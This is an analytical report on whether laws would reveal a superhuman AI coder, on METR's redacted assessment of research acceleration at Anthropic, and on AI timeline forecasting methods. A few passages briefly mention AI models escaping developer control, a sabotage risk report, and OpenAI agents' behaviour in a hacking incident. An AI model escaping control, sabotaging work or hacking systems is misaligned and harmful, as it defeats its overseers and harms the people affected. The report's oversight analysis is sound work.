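SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Coding ability isn't one of these dangers by itself, so a developer would have to mention a superhuman coder (SC) only if it was relevant to assessing one of them. An SC that worked as intended wouldn't be a reportable safety incident.

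SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. It sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's August report probably didn't break this rule, since METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The law separately forbids misleading statements about whether a company follows its published framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, complains that Anthropic has written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the RSP, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Anthropic uses that document to comply with the law, a misleading statement about the RSP's factor of 2 might not break the second rule.

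New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor could in principle compare a developer's public claims with its internal records, as METR did at Anthropic, but only if the audit covered research speed.

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies place on the European market, so it largely does not cover models they use only for their own research. The accompanying code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, goes somewhat further. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when they assess risks, and it asks them to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far. The EU's AI Office can see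 these estimates, but companies need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that is necessary to reduce the risks.

| Law | What it requires for internal models | Who receives it | Would it reveal a superhuman coder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | No false or misleading statements, and fuller disclosure in an offering | Investors | Only if silence would make the company's other statements misleading, or if the rules for a filing require it |
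| California SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | A state office, in confidence | Only if it affects such a risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California, from 2027 | A state office | Only if it affects such a risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | The auditor | Depends on what the audit covers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Little for models used only in research | The AI Office | Probably not before release |

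None of these laws requires a company to tell the public that it has a superhuman coder (SC). The public would most likely learn of one through securities law, if the company was about to sell shares, because an SC would change its costs and prospects so much that a prospectus could hardly describe the business honestly without mentioning it. California's officials might hear of the SC within three months, but only if the company had decided that the SC made a catastrophe more likely.

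## METR's assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

No law requires developers to tell the public how fast their research is going, so outsiders learn only what a developer publishes or lets others inspect. Anthropic has allowed the most thorough inspection so far. METR's staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November.

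METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent a further speedup. It did not test whether Anthropic had a superhuman coder (SC), but its assessment is relevant to SC forecasts because forecasters expect AI to speed up research noticeably before it can do all the coding.

### What METR could see

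Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of its training compute, and data on how efficient its training methods had become. METR also saw figures for headcount, lines of code, and spending on AI agents, as well as surveys of how much AI helped each team. Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's summary at length, adds that METR interviewed key staff about 15 times.

The data on unreleased models would have been the hardest for an outsider to get another way. The Indian Express reports that three of these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

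Anthropic withheld a small amount of information from METR that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring acceleration than they did. Their help made METR less likely to misread the data, but it also gave employees of the company under review some influence over the evidence.

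METR takes no payment for such work, but it says on its website that it uses its free access from developers for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

### Comparing two growth rates

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. This kind of index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

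METR estimated that Anthropic's models have gained 1.9 times as many points per year since October 2025 as they did before then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR wrote in its report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that Anthropic "appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before.

The pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) estimates in *dprkay's Shortform* that the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15. The estimated acceleration depends on both rates, and METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration would be a factor of 1.6 if a normal rate was 18 points a year, and 2.4 if it was 12.

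METR's overall judgment is less precise than the index. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, and NDTV reports that the team disagreed somewhat. A range wider than the statistical interval seems sensible, because the interval can't account for the possibility that the AECI is a poor measure of capability.

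The AECI covers tasks with checkable answers, on which AI tends to do best, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. But METR notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in the models' real-world impact. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. Such tuning would exaggerate the acceleration only if it had become stronger since October 2025.

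Revenue doesn't provide a clear check. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Combined growth would therefore speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company grew any faster.

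### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Those models must have scored above the existing trend line, because models on the line would have left the estimate at 1.7 and only made it more certain.

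From a baseline of 15 points a year, an acceleration of 1.7 means a gain of 25.5 points in a year, and an acceleration of 1.9 means 28.5. The 3-point difference is less than six weeks of progress at the faster rate, so the move from 1.7 to 1.9 is weak evidence that progress sped up further between the two estimates.

The unreleased models were more useful for answering the objection that growth only looked faster because of a single jump, Mythos Preview, which was much better than the models before it. Suppose an index usually gains 15 points a year, but one year it also jumps by 13.5 points. It gains 28.5 points that year, or 1.9 times the usual amount, although the underlying rate hasn't changed. Mowshowitz says that someone could argue for this explanation from the public models alone, but that the scores of the newer internal models rule it out.

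A jump could still explain part of the result. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, the growth rate after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier rate. If the change in slope began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the new model to affect research, the ratio was 1.69. A trend that left out the Mythos models rose by about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points dprkay found for the Mythos models, possibly because other models were catching up by learning from Mythos.

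The graphs, which dprkay drew with a Claude model, are informal and use few data points. The estimate depends on the choice of trend line, but in every version growth is faster than it was before October 2025. Dprkay guesses that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently. The choice of trend line matters for extrapolation because a jump from one unusually good model may not happen again.

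### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae, and said the number was very uncertain. With Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times its old level, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.72 times the old one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the full report. In the published part of the argument, METR mainly rules out other causes. Because improvements get harder to find, METR thought a large speedup would be surprising and would require some input to research to grow much faster than before. It was confident that training compute had not grown that much faster. Interviews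 and surveys were also consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

The finding about compute is one of the most valuable in the assessment because outsiders had been guessing. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have used more compute than usual for Mythos Preview, in which case progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR had the actual figures, which don't support extra training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But the finding doesn't cover the compute researchers use for experiments, and more of that could also have helped.

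Hiring is another possible cause. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring, one of whom called it the biggest factor. But as improvements get harder to find, companies need a growing staff just to maintain their pace. Hiring would explain an acceleration only if the number of researchers had begun to grow faster, or if the new hires were unusually good.

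Another quotation shows how much the redactions weaken this part of the case. A researcher identified as L begins with "My favored interpretation", and the rest is "[redacted non-AI factor]". The reader learns that somebody at Anthropic preferred an explanation other than AI for at least some of the evidence, but not what it was.

The 80% figure also doesn't apply to the whole year. METR thought other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since then. This fits Anthropic's explanation that its staff made the advances behind Mythos Preview without much help from AI.

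Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". That description might still fit a company with an SC, because people would still be choosing the experiments, but it would not fit a company with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

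### What a doubling implies for researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her argument has three steps:

1. *Algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast.* Models get better because developers use more compute for training and because better algorithms make that compute go further. Suppose each of these used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
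2. *Researchers have to speed up by more than that.* Finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb–Douglas, in which the two matter equally and progress is proportional to the square root of labour. With the compute for experiments unchanged, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. *The speedup has to keep growing.* Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months, researchers would need to be about 10 times as fast.

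She means that researchers would do everything 10 times as fast, including thinking and reading, which is worth much more than having 10 times as many people.

Cotra notes that her result is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls, but she calls it very uncertain. The assumption in step 2 has an especially large effect. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast and progress depends on the square root of labour (a power of 0.5), researchers need to be 6.3 times as fast. They need to be 3.7 times as fast with a power of 0.7, and 21 times as fast with a power of 0.3. Because the calculation is so sensitive and the poll is informal, their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

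Kwa used Anthropic's merged code to estimate a much lower uplift, about 2.5. In Cotra's model, with each source contributing half of the old growth, this would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's plausible range. The code was from the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's staff have had stronger models since, so both estimates could have been right when they were made. But if the uplift was still 2.5 in October, AI could hardly have caused 80% of a twofold acceleration unless progress in algorithms depended almost entirely on labour.

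A comparison with the original forecast is also inconclusive. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an SC would make algorithms improve 5 times as fast as they would without AI, whereas METR's estimate implies that algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast as they used to. Without AI, progress would probably be slower now than before, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. AI's effect is therefore probably larger than 2 to 3 times, but nobody knows by how much.

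As Cotra reads the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, the doubling counts towards the policy's threshold as long as AI is a plausible cause of it, so an AI contribution of 1.72 wouldn't by itself keep Anthropic below the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

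METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

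The missing material includes METR's detailed description of the data it saw and, according to Mowshowitz, its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The bottleneck analysis would have been especially useful. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An outside expert can't judge whether another change is likely without knowing what the earlier ones were.

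Anthropic says it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is more convincing for withholding the causes of the speedup than for withholding its size, but KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the speedup.

METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for questions this important. Even if METR is honest, its judgment could be wrong, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another careful group with the same documents might have estimated 1.5 or 2.5.

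Brinsa complained that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". Mowshowitz also wanted fewer redactions, but thought them acceptable if the alternative was no report. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read the full report. If a committee read it in private, it could give the evidence a second review without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

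McCandlish promised an analysis from Anthropic itself. It could fill some of the gaps, but only if the company published details that it had made METR remove. Because the analysis would be self-reported, it could not independently confirm METR's findings.

### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR had checked Anthropic's claims several times before, under different terms.

| Subject | What METR had | Limits |
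|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk report, 2025 | Unredacted internal documents and sample data | Couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of key assumptions |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Some non-public material, partly from earlier work | Didn't review whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Access to the model over 10 business days | Anthropic could edit the summary |
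| Acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

For the 2025 review, METR saw the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 didn't exceed one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also saw an unredacted draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's teams.

METR's review of the February 2026 risk report is good evidence that it is willing to contradict Anthropic. METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, which matters in a survey of only 16 people. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and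 wrote an updated review to match, but recommended that readers use the original review.

In its updated review, METR notes that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had shared some non-public material with METR, partly for the review and partly through other projects, but METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

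In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release. METR used five tasks, including a limited version of the NanoGPT speedrun, to help judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research or would do so once staff used the new model. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text. Anthropic therefore had more influence over the wording than in November, when it could only remove information.

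A test of a single model also gives much less direct evidence of acceleration than the company's records do. Opus 5.5 might do well on all five tasks without speeding up Anthropic's research much, if the researchers were mostly waiting for experiments to finish.

### Embedded evaluators and other developers

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company on a continuing basis. The news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. McCandlish says METR's assessment began well before Anthropic's pledge and is separate from it, but calls the assessment "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea".

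METR's project ended in October, after Anthropic had finished training three new models in about four months, so its estimate could be out of date within a few months. Embedded evaluators could update the estimate with each new model and see much sooner whether the faster pace was continuing.

Embedded evaluators would be less useful to readers if Anthropic could redact their findings as heavily as it redacted METR's. Readers would get a more recent assessment but would be no better able to check it. A promise to give evaluators access is therefore much more useful if the developer also specifies what they may publish.

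METR's acceleration assessment covers only Anthropic. METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face hacking incident and published the results in August 2026, but that investigation didn't measure the pace of OpenAI's research. A similar assessment of OpenAI would also help explain Anthropic's results. If progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by about as much over the same period, causes specific to Anthropic, such as its hiring, would be less likely explanations.

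## How independent forecasters arrive at a date

Most published dates for a superhuman coder (SC) come from extending a trend. A forecaster picks a measure that has grown fairly steadily, such as time horizons, guesses what level it will have reached when the milestone arrives, and calculates how long it will take to get there. In November 2026, forecasters began to factor in METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which moved some forecasts by years.

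### Extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods for the April 2025 forecast that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario. One extended the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, and they estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. That estimate has held up well. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days (4.2 months) since 2023.

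If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, the time it takes to reach a target H is

months = T × log₂(H / H₀)

A work-month is about 167 hours, or 667 times as long as 15 minutes. Reaching it takes 9.4 doublings, or 42 months, which gives a date of September 2028. Reaching ten work-years, or 20,000 hours, takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months, which gives April 2031.

These targets are close to the ones the forecasters chose. Jurkovic thought an SC would need an 80% horizon of 1.5 months on METR's tasks. Lifland thought it would need ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than five years. His target was high partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR times are slower than top engineers. For real work timed on the best engineers,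 the estimate was six months.

The doublings might also get faster. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each one would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, and a 10% chance that it would lengthen. His reason for expecting faster doublings was that, for people, a two-month task doesn't seem much harder than a one-month task, whereas a two-day task may need skills that a one-day task doesn't. If each doubling takes 10% less time, n doublings take

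months = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The table also includes a smaller reduction of 5%, for comparison.

| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 5% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months | 34 months |
| Ten work-years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 51 months |
| Any target, however long | No limit | No limit | 45 months | 90 months |

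### What is wrong with the faster curve

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. A computational physicist who went through the forecasters' code in 2025 objected that this date barely depends on how capable AI was at the start. If the 80% horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching ten work-years would take 52 doublings instead of 16, but only about 45 months instead of 37. The formula would put even a nearly useless system less than four years away from a superhuman coder, so its forecast can't depend much on the data.

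An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the idea isn't absurd in itself. But the date depends heavily on the 10%, which the forecasters treated as certain although they varied most of the other numbers in their simulation. The critic also thought their reasons for the 10% were weak. A recent speedup in the trend fits many curves, and very long tasks might be harder for AI to learn because there are fewer examples of them.

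Some evidence supports faster growth in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well straight lines and accelerating curves predicted results not used to fit them. Three of the four metrics, including METR's 50% horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so growth could have moved once to a faster steady rate instead of getting faster with every doubling.

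Lifland read the critique before it came out, accepted parts of it and agreed to drop one of his arguments for the faster curve. He had already revised the model in May 2025 in response to feedback, which moved its median date for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029, and a later version treated the 10% as uncertain. The critic thought most of the objections still applied. In December 2025, the forecasters added a note saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They considered this unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That is a reasonable defence of making the forecast, but it also means the simulation's output was less objective than it looked.

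### AI's help along the way, and a coding error

The hand calculations leave out the help that AI gives its developers before a superhuman coder (SC) arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic included this help by measuring the remaining distance in months of progress at the 2024 pace and letting progress speed up as the distance shrank. The critic pointed out that this made the curve bend upwards even in the simulations with a constant doubling time.

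The code for this step contained a mistake. In the forecasters' example, AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the SC arrives. They meant to interpolate the part of each number above 1, which gives a multiplier halfway there of

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^0.5 ≈ 1.87

The code interpolated the whole numbers instead:

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^0.5 ≈ 3.06

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error that had given the model's simulated developers far too much help from AI in the middle of the forecast. They said it had shifted the model's median by about nine months.

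A rough calculation gives about the same figure. Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. If AI speeds up only that half, 73 months of progress at the 2024 pace would take just under 48 months with the intended formula and just over 38 with the faulty one. So the error was not large enough to explain why the forecast was so early. The faster curve and the assumption that AI would help a lot before it could do all the coding mattered more. Together they explain how Lifland could require a ten-year horizon and still get a median of 2027 from this method.

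### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The second method began with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR scored by how much a solution improves the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, and the median person scored 0.66 after eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which they thought was roughly the level of the best human. Extending the scores along an S-shaped curve put saturation in 2026, though Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

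An AI at that level would still fall well short of a superhuman coder (SC). The forecasters listed what it would lack and guessed how many months of progress at the 2024 pace each gap would take to close. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a professional forecasting group, made their own guesses.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
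| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The 30-fold speed and number of agents | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because adding medians understates the total when some gaps could take a very long time to close. They do show where the forecasters disagreed. FutureSearch gave a shorter estimate than the others for long tasks, the gap for which measurements existed, and much longer estimates for vague goals and for whatever the list had missed. In developers' records from 2026, agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks, which suggests that FutureSearch was right to worry about those last two gaps.

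The next table gives median dates for an SC. The last row gives each forecaster's overall view, which also accounts for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | No forecast |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| 80% range, overall | 2026 to after 2050 | 2026 to 2040 | 2027 to after 2050 |

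None of the overall medians is 2027, the year when the scenario takes place. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their modal, or single most likely, year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians are later because an SC could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which would mean the team saw about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast.

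### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from assuming less help from AI before full automation.

The new model tracks effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. If a company finds a training method that needs half the compute for the same result, its effective compute doubles. The forecasters use time horizons only to guess how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) would need. As AI takes over coding, and later the choice of experiments, effective compute grows faster. The model can therefore continue past the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and beyond.

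By April 2026 the median dates for an AC had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, because of METR's new task suite and results for recent models. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

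The new doubling time probably mattered more than the lower target. Cutting the target from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. If the 80% horizon at the time was one hour, a one-year target was 11 doublings away. Those would take 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one, a difference of 16 months.

The forecasters also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept saying, in public and in private, that automated research would come sooner than the forecasters expected. So the forecasts were not fully independent of the developers' claims even before METR's report.

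### Uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the forecasters no longer trusted time horizons as their main guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extend the uplift in coding. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

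months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

An advantage of this method is that the date isn't very sensitive to the estimate of uplift, which differs widely between METR's trial and Anthropic's staff. Replacing 1.2 with 4 moves the date by only 20 months. The doubling time is harder to estimate. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further in deference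 to colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argued that staff exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless it had been getting worse. But the doubling time depends heavily on the earlier survey figure, because that figure was close to 1. If true uplift had been 1.5 at the start instead of 1.25, the amount above 1 would have grown only sixfold.

The third method used revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the forecasters guessed what revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. This method is less direct, because revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute goes to customers.

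The forecasters combined the three methods in the AI Futures Model and then adjusted the result by judgment. These were their dates for an AC:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland pushed his date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. In 2025 he had similarly chosen 2030 for a superhuman coder, although the model's median was December 2028.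 In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked better.

From August on, the forecasts were also explicitly conditional on companies going as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters admitted that they had been unclear about this before, so some of the change between updates could come from answering a slightly different question.

### Grading AI 2027

The scenario's writers can also forecast by measuring how quickly its predictions are coming true and stretching the remaining dates to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70 to 90% in August.

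The scenario puts full coding automation around the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 75% of that pace, automation would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. At 65%, it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it even later, around mid-2028, because they thought growth in compute and staff would slow.

The predictions varied widely in accuracy, which a single percentage doesn't show. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve. That curve contained an error and didn't match any run of the model.

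AI's help with research was far behind most of the other measures, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. As a result, AI's help had only reached the scenario's starting level by the end of that year. This measure is more relevant to a forecast of coding automation than revenue or company valuations, and it suggested a later date than the average did.

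### The update of 10 November 2026

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the same measure had moved five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They combined METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's pace had increased and how much of the increase came from AI, and concluded that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its earlier level.

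It was also a big surprise, because the August model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup that large by November. The chance was low because overall progress speeds up much less than researchers' output does. In Cotra's simple model, doubling researchers' output makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, and making progress 1.7 times as fast would take nearly six times the output. In August, Kokotajlo had thought that AI was only doubling the speed of coding, the part of the work it helps with most.

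The authors now expect a SAR in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In August Kokotajlo had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The authors reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | What it extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
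| Automation levels | The shares of research work Anthropic says Claude collaborates on or leads | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Reported uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in which AI keeps improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
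| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The argument relies heavily on the research taste method because it doesn't assume that AI will speed up progress any further. If AI's ability to choose good experiments keeps improving at the recent rate, it will reach the level of a SAR before the end of 2027. There is some evidence that this ability is already high. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited in the August update, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research decisions with checkable outcomes. But recent models failed to design AI tests that METR's staff found useful. AI may be getting good at choosing between experiments when there is a clear measure of success, but still be poor at deciding what is worth measuring.

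The filtered model gives the earliest date and deserves the least confidence. The authors kept its old assumptions and discarded every simulation that didn't match the new estimate, leaving a small set of runs that had been very unlikely under the model. When something happens that had less than a 4% chance under a model, the model's assumptions are probably wrong somewhere, and the runs that match could be right about November for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required the speedup to have been 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. They said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

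The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027 implies an automated coder (AC) by then too, because a SAR has to do all the coding. It doesn't imply a superhuman coder (SC) as defined in April 2025, because that definition has 30-fold conditions that the newer definition of a SAR lacks.

### How much depends on redacted evidence

Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their November forecast. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, and the estimated AI-driven speedup is sensitive to that share. If AI caused only 40% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it would have raised the pace to about 1.36 times the old one instead of 1.7. METR also wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. With an 80% share, the AI-driven speedup would then be between 1.24 and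 2.6, and the low end would hardly have justified a new forecast.

Someone who had trusted the August model should also have asked whether METR's estimate might be wrong. Suppose an investigation like METR's would produce a figure this high 60% of the time if the true speedup was at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it was lower. A forecaster who started with a 4% chance of such a speedup should then raise it to only 20%. To be convinced, a forecaster has to think either that METR was very unlikely to be wrong or that the August model never deserved much trust. The second is easy to believe, since the model depended on guesses about uplift that its authors had always called uncertain.

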